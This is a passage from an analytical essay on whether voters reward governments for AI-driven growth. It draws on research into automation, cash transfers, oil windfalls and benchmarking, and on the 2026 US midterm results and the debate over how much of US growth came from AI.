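Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each voter's exposure to robots from the jobs someone with that voter's background would probably have held before the robots arrived, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. They didn't rely on current jobs because a welder whose factory has automated may now drive a delivery van. More exposed voters were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants and other cultural attitudes.

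Other people gain from new technology, and they vote as economic voting predicts. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017. When an industry invested more in computers and software, its workers with middling or high education did better financially. They also became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives, and to support whichever party was in government. They were a large group of ordinary office workers, and their gains were modest.

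Whether a government benefits from automation therefore depends on how many people gain and how many lose. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, who were a minority concentrated in particular regions. AI can do office work, so it could harm many of the people whom computers helped in Britain. If they stopped supporting the government, it would lose some of its most reliable voters.

However, a government can lose votes without having to change its policy on AI. Nicole Wu found in 2022 that American workers tend to blame trade and immigration for insecurity that automation has caused. If people who lost work to AI did the same, they could vote out one government after another and get new tariffs and border controls each time, while AI went on replacing workers. Voters would not have rewarded governments for the boom, contrary to premise 2, but their influence would still have declined.

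### Votes where employers were hiring for AI

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) offers some of the first evidence on how AI itself has affected votes. It compares the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections in 2,715 American counties, using online job advertisements to find where employers wanted AI skills.

For each occupation in a county, they measured how much the share of vacancies asking for AI skills had changed. They multiplied each change by the occupation's share of the county's workers in about 2009, and added up the results to get the county's score. If accountants made up 10% of a county's workers, and the share of accounting vacancies asking for AI skills rose by one percentage point, accountants would add 0.1 points to the county's score (10% of 1).

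A difference of about 0.1 points, or one standard deviation, was associated with a gain of 3.4 percentage points in the Democratic vote share. The Democrats held the presidency, so this looks like economic voting. The gain was about 5 points in strongly Republican counties and about 2 points in strongly Democratic ones. In surveys, approval of Joe Biden rose mainly among moderates, who were also less likely to be unemployed and more likely to say the economy was doing well. Antoniades and colleagues explain the gain in Democratic counties differently. The share of people with university degrees had increased there, and graduates tend to vote Democratic, so AI jobs may have attracted new Democrats without changing how existing residents voted.

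The effect seems too large for its supposed cause, since one additional AI vacancy in every thousand would hardly improve enough lives to move 3.4% of the vote. AI hiring may instead have been most common in places that were doing well for other reasons. Antoniades and colleagues try to rule this out by controlling for robots, Chinese imports, Covid-19 and much else, and they find no similar effect between 2016 and 2020, before employers had widely adopted AI. They are also unclear about which party counties switched to. In their main estimate counties switch to the Democrats, but in a later passage some switch to the Republicans.

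They also cannot separate support for the incumbent from support for the Democrats, because the incumbent was a Democrat. They cite research on the American fracking boom, in which new oil and gas income helped Republicans and made them twice as likely to unseat a Democrat. A local boom can evidently help a party that isn't in office. The Democrats lost the 2024 election, so any help AI hiring gave them in particular counties was not enough nationally.

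Antoniades and colleagues studied a period in which AI was mostly creating jobs, and they say the pattern could change as employers find more work for AI to do. Research on fear of AI doesn't settle what would happen then. Some experiments find that workers feel less secure after reading about AI, but Antoniades and colleagues point out that these experiments ask people to imagine losing their jobs. They add that Andrew Yang ran for president in 2020 on the danger of technological unemployment and attracted little support. But his campaign came before ChatGPT, and by August 2026, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

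### Wages that rise before they collapse

If AI could eventually do all human work, wages might rise for some time and then collapse. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe this path in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. They treat the economy as many tasks, and machines can do a growing share of them. The tasks depend on each other. In a hospital, for example, faster blood tests are of limited use if there are too few nurses.

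While important tasks still need people, adding machines raises wages. Goods that machines can produce become plentiful, so the tasks that only people can do limit total production, and employers pay more for people to do them. But each advance in AI leaves fewer tasks that need people. Eventually there are too many people for the remaining tasks, so some have to compete with machines, and pay falls to what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

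In a simplified version of the model, output is

Y = 1 / (p²/K + (1 − p)²/L)

where p is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the quantity of machines and L is the number of workers, which stays at 1. The wage is the extra output that a little more labour would add, or Y² × (1 − p)². The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks machines can do (p) | 50% | 70% | 90% |
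| Machines (K) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Output (Y) | 2.67 | 4.71 | 9.00 |
| Wage | 1.78 | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Labour share | 67% | 42% | 11% |

The formula works for the first two columns. In the last column, people have only a tenth of the tasks to themselves, so some people take on work that machines can also do. One unit of labour then produces as much as one unit of machinery, so output is the sum of the two (8 + 1) and the wage is 1.

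Between the early and middle columns, wages rise by 12% and output by 76%, while the labour share falls from two-thirds to well under half. This is relative disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense, because workers are better off than ever but the economy depends on them much less. A government facing an election at this point could truthfully say that both output and wages had risen. By the late column, output has nearly doubled again, but wages have halved.

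In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, AI takes 20 years to master every human task. Wages could rise through several elections, so voters could reward governments repeatedly while labour's share of income declined. In a faster scenario, AI takes five years, and wages might fall after only one American presidential election.

The date of that election would matter a great deal. Bartels found that income growth in the second year of a president's term had no effect on the vote at the end of it, while growth in the election year had a large one. If wages rose for three years and collapsed in the fourth, voters would blame the government for the collapse and give it hardly any credit for the rise. If wages collapsed a few months after the election, voters would already have rewarded the government for the rise.

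The weak point of premise 1 is therefore that wages may not hide the loss of influence for very long. Once pay collapses, people have an ordinary economic reason to vote against the government, whether or not they care about their influence. But by then, a government or an AI company might no longer need much from them, and their votes could come too late to change anything.

Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising indefinitely if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But wages can also fall well before AI can do everything, if automation spreads faster than companies can build the machines to go with it. People would then notice the fall early, while they still had most of their influence.

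### Sharing out the money

A government could protect living standards by taxing AI profits and paying the money to households. People might become richer every year even as their wages disappeared, and their loss of influence could stay hidden for much longer. Premise 1 is most likely to hold in this version of the scenario. Premise 2 would depend on whether people reward governments for sending them money.

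Poor households in Uruguay seem to have become more supportive of a government that gave them money. A new left-wing government took office in 2005 and introduced PANES, a temporary programme that paid poor households a monthly sum worth about half their previously reported income. Officials calculated a poverty score for each applicant and paid only those beyond a fixed cut-off. Households just on either side of the cut-off were nearly identical except for the money, so Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared them to measure its effect. *Government Transfers and Political Support*, published in 2011, reports that households that received the payments were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one.

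The effect lasted after the payments had stopped, so people weren't simply supporting the government to keep receiving money. Manacorda and colleagues suggest that voters had learned from the programme that this government cared about people like them. But the study measured opinions in a survey, not votes, and PANES reached only about a tenth of households.

The evidence from Mexico is less encouraging for governments. In 1997 the Mexican government began the Progresa programme, which paid poor rural families who kept their children in school and took them for health checks. It chose at random which villages would join first, so by the presidential election of July 2000 some had been receiving money for about 21 months and others for only about six. Ana De La O found in 2013 that turnout and the governing party's vote were higher where the payments had started earlier. The opposition parties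 had not lost votes, so she concluded that the money had brought more of the governing party's supporters to the polls without winning over opposition voters. The governing party, which had been in power for 71 years, still lost the election.

In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (2020), Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera disputed her finding. After correcting the data and improving the statistical methods, they found no effect on support for the governing party. They also found no effect from Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance scheme that the government had introduced earlier in some randomly chosen areas than in others. In both programmes, fixed rules determined who received the benefit and politicians had little say. Imai and colleagues argue that voters therefore had no reason to credit the governing party.

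A cash programme can even help the opposition. Uganda's government gave groups of young people grants of nearly $400 per person to start businesses, choosing the groups at random from eligible applicants. Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala reported in 2018 that the grants had raised earnings by 38% after four years, but that recipients were no more likely to vote for the ruling party. Recipients campaigned and voted for the opposition slightly more than other applicants did. One possible reason is that people with their own income no longer needed favours from the ruling party and could vote as they liked.

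The effect on votes of an income paid from AI profits is hard to predict, because it would differ from all these programmes. If it went to everyone under a law that both main parties supported, it would resemble the Mexican schemes, and the incumbent might gain nothing. If one party introduced it and the other wanted to abolish it, voters would have a strong reason to support the first, whether or not it was in office. If the payments made up most of a household's income, recipients would also depend on the state much more than the Ugandan entrepreneurs, who had used a single grant to start earning for themselves. The state in turn would depend on AI companies for the revenue.

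Even if the payments won a government no votes, they could still keep it from losing them. The studies compare people who received money with similar people who didn't, most of whom carried on much as before. After a collapse in wages, people without the payments would be destitute, and a government that had let that happen would presumably lose heavily. A government might pay out a great deal of money to avoid this, even if nobody was grateful for it.

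## Credit for growth the government did not cause

An AI boom could raise most people's incomes even though the government did little to cause it. The growth would come largely from companies, many of them foreign, and from world markets for chips, energy and software. Growth with causes outside a government's control is windfall growth. Voters who wanted to keep competent politicians and remove incompetent ones would presumably ignore it, since they could not use it to judge competence. If they ignored it in an AI boom, premise 2 would fail. Researchers have tested whether voters ignore windfall growth by studying oil prices, commodity prices and American interest rates, which can make a place richer or poorer whatever its own politicians do.

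### Oil prices and American governors

The governor of Texas can't change the world price of oil. But when the price rises, Texas booms, while states with a lot of manufacturing slow down because their factories pay more for energy. The same price change helps some states and hurts others in the same year, so researchers can separate the effect of local prosperity from a change in the national mood. In *Are Voters Rational?*, Wolfers (2002) found that voters in oil-producing states tended to re-elect governors when the price rose and remove them when it fell.

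*Oil prices may make US voters swing* (Leigh and Wolfers, 2002) reports on a study of every governor's race since the Second World War. Voters did not tend to punish governors during national downturns, evidently because they blamed Washington. But they did not discount the effects of oil prices when judging governors. Leigh and Wolfers put this down to what psychologists call fundamental attribution error, the habit of overlooking circumstances when explaining a result.

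Both results would follow if voters compared their state with the rest of the country. *Relative Unemployment and Gubernatorial Popularity* reports that governors' approval depends on whether unemployment in their state is above or below the national average, whatever its level. A voter who makes this comparison excuses the governor for a national recession, because every state suffers, but rewards the governor of Texas for an oil boom, because Texas is then doing better than average. Wolfers also found that governors of states whose economies swung more widely than the nation's gained votes in national booms and lost them in recessions. AI would similarly favour places with many AI companies or data centres, and politicians there could get the credit.

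Some voters may be more careful to discount luck. Ebeid and Rodden (2006), in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, found that state economic conditions had little connection with governors' election results in states that relied on farming and natural resources, where a governor can do little about the economy. The connection was strong in other states. This need not contradict Wolfers, because voters in oil states could discount most of a boom and still give the governor some credit.

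### Presidents and the world economy

Many Latin American countries export mostly raw materials, such as copper, soya and oil. They also save little, so they depend on borrowing from abroad. Their economies boom when commodity prices are high and US interest rates are low, and their presidents control neither. In *Presidential success and the world economy*, Campello and Zucco (2016) found that presidents' popularity and prospects of re-election depended strongly on these outside conditions in a large group of countries in the region. Critics agree that the world economy matters to Latin American politics, but they doubt that low savings and commodity exports explain where it matters most.

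Campello and Zucco also used their model to forecast Brazil's 2014 presidential election. In Good Authority's *Do Brazilian voters distinguish merit from luck?*, they recall expecting President Dilma Rousseff to be re-elected, probably in the second round, even though first Marina Silva and then Aécio Neves led in the polls. Rousseff won the second round with 51.6% of the vote, but one correct forecast of such a close race is weak evidence for the model by itself.

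Michelle Bachelet's two terms as president of Chile offer a more telling comparison. She left office in 2010 with approval above 80%, after four years of mostly high copper prices. She returned in 2014 as the commodity boom was ending, and her approval fell below 25%. She was presumably about as competent as before. But a scandal over a property deal involving her family also hurt her, and Chileans argued bitterly about her tax and education reforms, so copper can't account for the whole fall.

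Unelected governments have benefited from windfalls too. Talvi and Martinez (2025), in *Fifty years of economic and political cycles in Latin America*, describe how foreign bank loans paid for a boom in the 1970s that helped keep the region's military dictatorships in power. By 1981 the military ruled 80% of Latin American countries, and people credited the boom to the order the military had restored. Then the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates to 20% to stop inflation at home, and the loans stopped. Within ten years nearly all the dictatorships had gone, though for many reasons besides the debt crisis.

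Leigh's *Does the world economy swing national elections?* estimated the effect of luck on a larger scale, using 268 elections held between 1978 and 1999. He counted world growth as luck and the difference between a country's growth and world growth as competence. Voters rewarded both, but they rewarded luck more. According to Harford (2009), in *How can we tell incompetent from unlucky government?*, an extra percentage point of world growth raised a government's chance of re-election from 57% to 64%. But the elections span only 22 years, so Leigh had about 22 annual figures for world growth. His estimate would be too high if anything else made voters everywhere kinder to governments in years of high world growth.

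Voters also blame governments for bad luck. *Reversal of Fortune for Political Incumbents after Oil Shocks* (Arezki, Djankov and colleagues, 2020) studied 207 elections in 50 democracies and found that rises in the oil price reduced incumbents' odds of re-election. The price rises slowed the growth of household consumption, which is probably why voters minded. If data centres pushed up the price of electricity around the world, voters could punish their governments for that as readily as they rewarded them for an AI boom.

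### Oil revenue in Brazilian municipalities

Brazil pays its coastal municipalities a share of the royalties from offshore oil. A fixed rule sets each municipality's share based on its position relative to the oil fields, so mayors can't influence it. Payments rose steeply after a 1997 law increased the royalties and production grew. Monteiro and Ferraz (2010), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, could therefore compare municipalities that received a lot of money with similar ones that received little.

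In 2000, the first election after the boom, the money gave sitting mayors, who had used it to hire more public employees, a large advantage. The advantage faded, and by 2008 mayors in towns with local media found it harder to win re-election. *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?* attributes the change to what voters knew. In 2000 they saw the new jobs but not the size of the windfall, and took the jobs as a sign of an able mayor. As they learned how much money had come in, they gave mayors less credit for the same jobs. But 2000 was also the first year in which Brazilian mayors could stand for re-election, so the evidence for the initial advantage comes from a single, rather unusual election.

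Later work on the same royalties points to a different explanation. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, found that oil money increased re-election where political institutions were weak. They expected this because mayors in such places can use the money to trade jobs and favours for votes (clientelism). Baragwanath found that incumbents won more often when people expected a higher oil price. She also found that a one-standard-deviation rise in royalties increased the share of funds that officials used corruptly by 29%.

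How long the reward lasts depends on which of these explanations is right. If voters mistake luck for ability, the reward should disappear once they know where the money came from. If they are trading their votes for jobs and favours, it can last as long as the money does. An AI boom would receive far more news coverage than royalty payments to a Brazilian town, so few voters would think that their government had produced it alone. They might still reward the government. Higher oil prices have helped governors in Texas, even though Texans know that their governor doesn't set the price.

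Voters who reward a government for a windfall may not be making a mistake. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that events outside a government's control would affect elections even if every voter were rational, because they change what voters can learn. Suppose one mayor has maintained the flood defences and another has neglected them. Voters cannot see the difference until a flood comes, and they then have good reason to remove the mayor who neglected the defences, even though neither mayor caused the flood. Voters could likewise learn from an AI boom which governments were able to build power stations quickly or retrain workers, and reward those governments without crediting them for AI itself.

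### Comparison with other countries

An AI boom that reached all rich countries would help their governments only if voters rewarded growth that other countries shared. Kayser and Peress (2012), in *Benchmarking across Borders*, found that voters in many democracies benchmark, meaning that they judge their own economy by comparing it with others. Like Leigh, they divided growth into an international part and a national part, but they found that voters held governments more accountable for the national part. Kayser and Peress think few voters look up foreign growth figures, and that voters instead pick up the comparison from journalists, who report, for instance, that a country is growing more slowly than its neighbours.

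Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville challenged this in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?* (2021). Their objection is easiest to follow in the equation that such studies use:

vote = a + b × (national growth − world growth) + c × world growth

If b is positive, it may seem that voters reward governments for outperforming other countries. But one can rearrange the equation without changing anything in it:

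vote = a + b × national growth + (c − b) × world growth

Here b is the effect of national growth when world growth stays the same, and it would be positive even if voters had never heard of another country. Benchmarking requires c − b to be negative, meaning that a government loses votes when other countries grow faster and its own country's growth stays the same. Arel-Bundock and colleagues tested this and found little sign of benchmarking. Kayser and Peress published a reply defending their result.

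Leigh found that luck counts for more than competence, so c is larger than b, the opposite of benchmarking. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of countries, because Leigh found that voters were more likely to reward competence where people were richer and better educated. He also looked at whether governments won re-election, while Kayser and Peress looked at their share of the vote.

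The table shows how much this matters in an AI boom. It assumes that growth is normally 2% everywhere, that AI raises the average to 6%, and that each point of growth adds 0.7 points to the government's vote, close to Fair's estimate for the United States. The last two columns show the change in the government's vote from an ordinary year.

| Country | Growth | Voters judge growth alone | Voters compare with the average |
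|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the others | 8% | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| At the average | 6% | +2.8 | 0 |
| Behind the others | 4% | +1.4 | −1.4 |

If voters judge only their own country's growth, every government gains votes when AI raises growth, as premise 2 requires. If voters instead compare their country's growth with that of other countries, governments as a group gain nothing, and a government whose country's growth rate has doubled can still lose votes because other countries are growing faster. Such benchmarking would therefore weaken premise 2, but it would also give each government a reason not to slow AI down unilaterally.

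Voters probably do something in between, and may not all use the same comparison. *Which Comparison Counts?* (2026), a survey experiment in Mexico, found that people preferred to compare their municipality with others nearby. In experiments in France, Germany and Britain during the Covid-19 pandemic, people who could choose a comparison tended to look for one that supported their existing view of the government. For example, an American who liked the president could compare the United States with Germany, while one who didn't could compare this year with last year.

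### Punishment, reward and time in office

Howard Bloom and Douglas Price suggested in 1975 that voters punish bad times without rewarding good ones. In elections to the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1970, the president's party lost votes when incomes had fallen but did not noticeably gain when incomes had risen. But Duch and Stevenson found no such imbalance in their surveys.

Whether voters give the government credit may depend on the kind of growth. Maloney and Pickering (2011), in *Voting and the macroeconomy*, divided growth in OECD countries (mostly rich democracies) into a long-run trend and fluctuations around it. They found that voters rewarded governments for strong trend growth during their term. In a sample of more than 400 general elections, governments lost votes in slumps below the trend, but upswings above it had no significant effect on their vote. An AI boom that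 lasted for years would raise the trend, so this finding is better news for governments than Bloom and Price's. A boom that came in bursts, with a crash in share prices or a wave of lay-offs between them, could lose a government more votes than it gained.

Governments also lose support simply by staying in office. Peter Nannestad and Martin Paldam estimated in 2002 that the average government in an established democracy loses about two and a quarter points of the vote over a term. This could happen just because voters punish bad years more than they reward good ones. If a government loses one point in a bad year and gains half a point in a good year, it ends up a point down after two of each, although the economy has done no worse than usual. Another explanation is that each decision annoys some people, who remember it longer than the people it pleases do.

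If each point of growth adds 0.7 points to the governing party's vote, an AI boom that raised growth by four points would add 2.8 points at each election. That would offset the average loss from one term in office, but not the accumulated loss of about four and a half points after two terms. This calculation is rough because it combines an American estimate with an average across countries, but it suggests that even a very large boom would not keep the same party in power indefinitely.

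### Norway in 2001 and 2005

Norway's government lost two elections in a row while the country was getting very rich from oil. The state owned much of the oil industry and had been putting its oil revenue into a national investment fund since 1996. In 2001 the United Nations ranked Norway first in the world for human development. Jens Stoltenberg's Labour government had been in office for a year and a half before the election that September. Labour's share of the vote fell from 35.0% to 24.3%, its worst result since the 1920s, and the government resigned.

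A centre-right coalition under Kjell Magne Bondevik took over. Between the 2001 and 2005 elections, the oil price more than doubled, the fund roughly doubled in value, and by 2005 the rest of the economy was growing strongly too. But the three governing parties fell from 37.5% to 26.8% of the vote, and Stoltenberg returned with a majority coalition.

Many Norwegians asked why such a rich country had hospital queues, worn-out schools and some of Europe's most expensive petrol. In 2001 the government had decided to spend only about 4% of the oil fund a year, to save money for later generations and avoid overheating the economy. The right-wing Progress Party wanted to spend more, and its share of the vote rose from 14.6% to 22.1% in 2005. The political scientist Ola Listhaug argued in 2005 that oil wealth had raised expectations faster than any government could meet them. He found that people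 dissatisfied with how politicians used the oil money trusted politicians less.

Both governments had problems besides rising expectations. Labour had gone through a public leadership struggle before 2001 and had begun to privatise the state oil and telephone companies, which many of its own voters opposed. Coalition parties often lose votes while governing together, as the Irish parties did in 2016. In 2009 Norwegians narrowly re-elected Stoltenberg's coalition, just after a financial crisis that had hurt most of Europe more than Norway. That result fits benchmarking rather well. Norwegians seem to have been harder to please when they compared their hospitals with the size of the fund than when they could compare their economy with other countries' economies.

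A government that collected large revenues from AI companies could have the same problem. If it saved the money, voters would see a growing fund and want to know why their own lives hadn't improved as much. If it spent the money, they might soon see the new level of services as normal.

### A voter who gets used to growth

People seem to get used to higher incomes within a few years. Rafael Di Tella, John Haisken-DeNew and Robert MacCulloch followed thousands of Germans from 1984 to 2000 and found that about 65% of the happiness people gained from a rise in income had disappeared four years later. People may not vote according to how happy they are, but the finding gives some idea of how fast their expectations could adjust between elections.

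Imagine a voter who rewards the government only for growth above what she expects. She starts out expecting 2% a year. After each four-year term, her expectation moves halfway towards the growth she has just seen:

new expectation = old expectation + 0.5 × (actual growth − old expectation)

If the voter is typical of the whole electorate, each point of growth above her expectation again adds 0.7 points to the government's vote share. In this example, AI raises growth to 6% for four terms, and growth slows to 4% in the fifth.

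| Election | Actual growth | Expected growth | Effect on the vote | Size of the economy (100 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 2% | +2.8 | 126 |
| Second | 6% | 4% | +1.4 | 159 |
| Third | 6% | 5% | +0.7 | 201 |
| Fourth | 6% | 5.5% | +0.35 | 254 |
| Fifth | 4% | 5.75% | −1.2 | 297 |

By the fourth election the economy is two and a half times its original size, but the government gains only about a third of a point for it. From the second election on, the reward is smaller than the share of the vote that governments lose on average from a term in office. At the fifth election the government loses votes with growth that would have won it 1.4 points at the start. It would lose about two and a half points if voters punished disappointment twice as hard as they rewarded success.

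Maloney and Pickering found that voters reward trend growth, which counts against this model if it means that expectations hardly adjust. But few of the rich democracies they studied had grown at 6% for sixteen years. Japan grew even faster under the Liberal Democratic Party, at close to 10% a year for much of the period from 1958 to 1972. Over those years the party's share of the vote fell from 57.8% to 46.9%, partly because people were leaving the countryside, where it was strongest, and new parties were competing for votes in the cities. It still won a majority of seats every time because its opponents were so divided.

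## The US midterm elections of 2026

In the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, President Donald Trump's Republican Party suffered the heaviest defeat that either party has had in the House of Representatives for 50 years. The elections took place during a boom in AI investment, when output was growing fast, share prices had risen and unemployment was low. Under premise 2, voters reward governments for visible prosperity, so the Republicans should have done reasonably well.

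### The result

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term and fill all 435 House seats and about a third of the 100 Senate seats. In the House races, 56% of voters chose Democrats and 42% chose Republicans, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). A month later, a recount in southern Minnesota gave the Democrats their 260th seat, by 317 votes out of about 325,000, as Ewall-Wice reported in *Republicans Face Ultimate Humiliation With Red Seat Flip* (2026). The Republican who lost had won the district by 17 points in 2024.

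The Democrats' House majority is their largest since the 1990 election, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026). They have 46 more seats than they held on election day. Republicans have 173, and two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on 12 December. In the Senate, the Democrats took nine seats from the Republicans, the most since 1958, rising from 47 seats to 56, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

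The Democrats were expected to win, but not by as much as they did. In August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) put them seven points ahead in the House vote, give or take five, with 230 House seats (a range of 211 to 253) and 51 Senate seats (47 to 55). All three results were above the forecast ranges.

### Output, prices and pay before the vote

The Commerce Department published its first estimate of third-quarter growth on 29 October, five days before the election. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, up from 2.2% in the spring, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Business investment grew at a 12.7% rate, and investment in computers and other information-processing equipment at 37.4%, while house building shrank. On 25 November the department raised its estimate of growth to 4.3% because investment and consumer spending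 had been higher than it first thought, according to Silva Santos's *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

The 4.3% growth figure was published too late to influence any voter, and the 3.4% figure too late to influence people who voted early. But growth can affect people's jobs and pay before statisticians measure it, so the late publication doesn't explain why voters didn't reward it.

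Other figures were mixed. The S&P 500 had risen more than 10% since the start of the year, and unemployment was 4.2%. Annual consumer price inflation was 3.7%, up from 3% when Trump's second term began in January 2025. Petrol cost more than $4 a gallon.

Pay had barely kept up with prices. Total wages rose by 4.2% over the year, or 0.6% after inflation, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. Including benefits such as health insurance, the real increase was 0.9%. These are totals, so if more people were working, the average worker gained even less.

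Consumer spending nevertheless grew at a rate of 3.8%. The National Memo attributes this partly to households drawing on their savings, but more to richer households spending their gains from rising share prices. The result was a mild form of the gap between output and income that makes vote equations give different predictions. Reuters' *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise* noted the stark contrast between the growth figures and households' gloomy view of the economy.

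### How much of the growth came from AI

The election is a test of an AI boom only if AI caused the growth, and economists disagree about whether it did. Estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 range from zero to 92%. Most of the disagreement is about imported computer chips.

Statisticians add up GDP from what people, companies and governments spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

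When an American company installs a chip made in Taiwan, statisticians calculating GDP count its price as investment, then subtract the same amount as an import because the chip was made abroad. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported equipment, investment rises by $100 million and GDP by $40 million. In this example, an economist who looks only at investment will credit AI with two and a half times as much growth as one who subtracts the imports.

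| Who made the estimate | Period | AI's contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard University | First half of 2025 | 92% of growth |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | First nine months of 2025 | 39% of growth |
| Joseph Politano, economic analyst | 2025 | 0.2 of 2.2 percentage points |
| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | 2025 | "Basically zero" |

Furman's figure, which Gizmodo cites alongside Hatzius's, covers all investment in information-processing equipment and software. The St. Louis figure also includes software, computers and research that may have had nothing to do with AI. Hannah Rubinton, who helped produce it, thinks it is probably the upper limit and has said AI isn't "propping up the economy".

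A calculation by Federal Reserve economists is the easiest to interpret because it uses one definition of AI spending throughout. They found that this spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimated that technology investment accounted for 44% to 50% of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, depending on the definition, before subtracting imports. Analysts at the firm Euler calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*). That subtraction only cancels out the equal amount the equipment added to investment, so it doesn't support Kommersant's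 conclusion that AI investment is holding growth back. AI spending would reduce growth only if it displaced spending on things made in America.

AI investment may have displaced some other activity. The National Memo reports that companies in parts of the country couldn't find construction workers, and that construction other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025. But none of the import calculations count the holidays and restaurant meals that people bought because their AI shares had gone up. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that the estimate of zero is incomplete. AI's direct contribution to growth was probably small, and its total contribution is unknown.

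Either way, the growth came far more from building AI than from using it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine prosperity in which AI does the work and goods become cheap. But in the third quarter of 2026, the price of computers and related equipment was rising at 13.1% a year, after falling for decades, because AI companies were buying so many. Productivity (output per hour of work) was growing by about 2% a year, more slowly than in the technology boom of the 1990s. Voters had been living with the costs of an AI boom, while most of its benefits, if they come, were still ahead.

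### What voters said about prices and AI

The largest source on what voters were thinking is the AP Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS ran for the Associated Press and six other media organisations. SSRS interviewed more than 100,000 voters in all 50 states, nearly all of them between 22 October and election day. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) gives the poll's margin of sampling error as 0.6 percentage points. That is very small, but the poll combined a random sample with people SSRS had not chosen at random, and a large sample doesn't correct for any way those people were unusual.

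About nine in ten voters called the cost of living a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. About seven in ten said the economy favours the wealthy, as did a majority of Californians with household incomes of $300,000 or more. About six in ten thought AI would hurt society more than help it. But only about a quarter called AI crucial to their vote, compared with about half for high prices and slightly more for government corruption.

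The fact that nine in ten voters gave the cost of living such weight explains very little of the result. About six in ten of them chose a Democrat, and so did 56% of all voters. When nearly everyone says that an issue matters, including most of those who vote for the government, the answer can't be used to distinguish one side's voters from the other's. People also tend to agree that a serious problem is important when an interviewer asks them about it.

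Poll questions about blame are more useful. About two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had fuelled inflation. In 2022, when prices were rising much faster, only about half said the same of Joe Biden's policies.

The exit polls, which interviewed thousands of voters at polling places and in the weeks before, had similar results. In early results from CBS News (2026), more than twice as many voters said their finances had got worse as said they had got better. Most said inflation had caused their family hardship, and about one in five called the hardship severe. More voters viewed the economy negatively than in 2024, when the same complaint helped Trump win. CBS News later reported that voters who thought the economy was bad mostly chose Democrats, as did those whose own finances had got worse. The two polls are not fully independent, because CBS News is one of the organisations behind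 the AP Voter Poll.

Party loyalty probably influenced these answers, as it does in other surveys about the economy. CBS News also found slightly more Democrats among the voters than in the previous two elections. But loyalty can't easily explain why independents, whose support was decisive, also favoured the Democrats.

The exit polls also found that more voters expected AI to do harm than good. In every state with a close Senate race, a majority opposed building a data centre in their own community. Yet voters in the AP poll were split on which party would handle AI better, according to a second report from Boston 25 News (2026). Trump had encouraged the AI boom and resisted stricter federal oversight, but the Democrats had not become the clear choice of voters worried about AI.

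### Tariffs and the Iran war

Many voters blamed the tariffs Trump had put on imports starting in 2025 and the war he had begun against Iran in February 2026. Most people in the exit polls said the tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. About a quarter of Republicans agreed about the war.

Tariffs make imported goods more expensive, and the war pushed up the price of oil, so prices, tariffs and the war are not three separate explanations. The voters most worried about paying for petrol were also the most likely to disapprove of the attack. Some people would have opposed the war regardless of petrol prices, but voters in general said the war was less of a factor than the cost of living.

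The comparison with 2022 suggests that blame mattered more than the rate of inflation. In 2022 inflation peaked at 9%, and the Democrats, who held the presidency, lost nine House seats. In 2026 inflation was under 4%, and the Republicans lost about five times as many. The Democrats also had help in 2022, as smotus points out, because the Supreme Court had just ended the constitutional right to abortion and Trump had made himself a central figure in the campaign although he was out of office. Still, voters could blame the pandemic for Biden's inflation, while Trump had announced the tariffs himself and found it harder to blame them on anything else. Shortly before the vote, he told a rally in Iowa that prices were "coming way down".

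This fits the finding that economic voting is strongest where voters can see who is responsible. It suggests that a government may struggle to get credit for AI, because AI comes from private companies whose names voters know, while tariffs come from orders the president signs.

### The usual midterm loss

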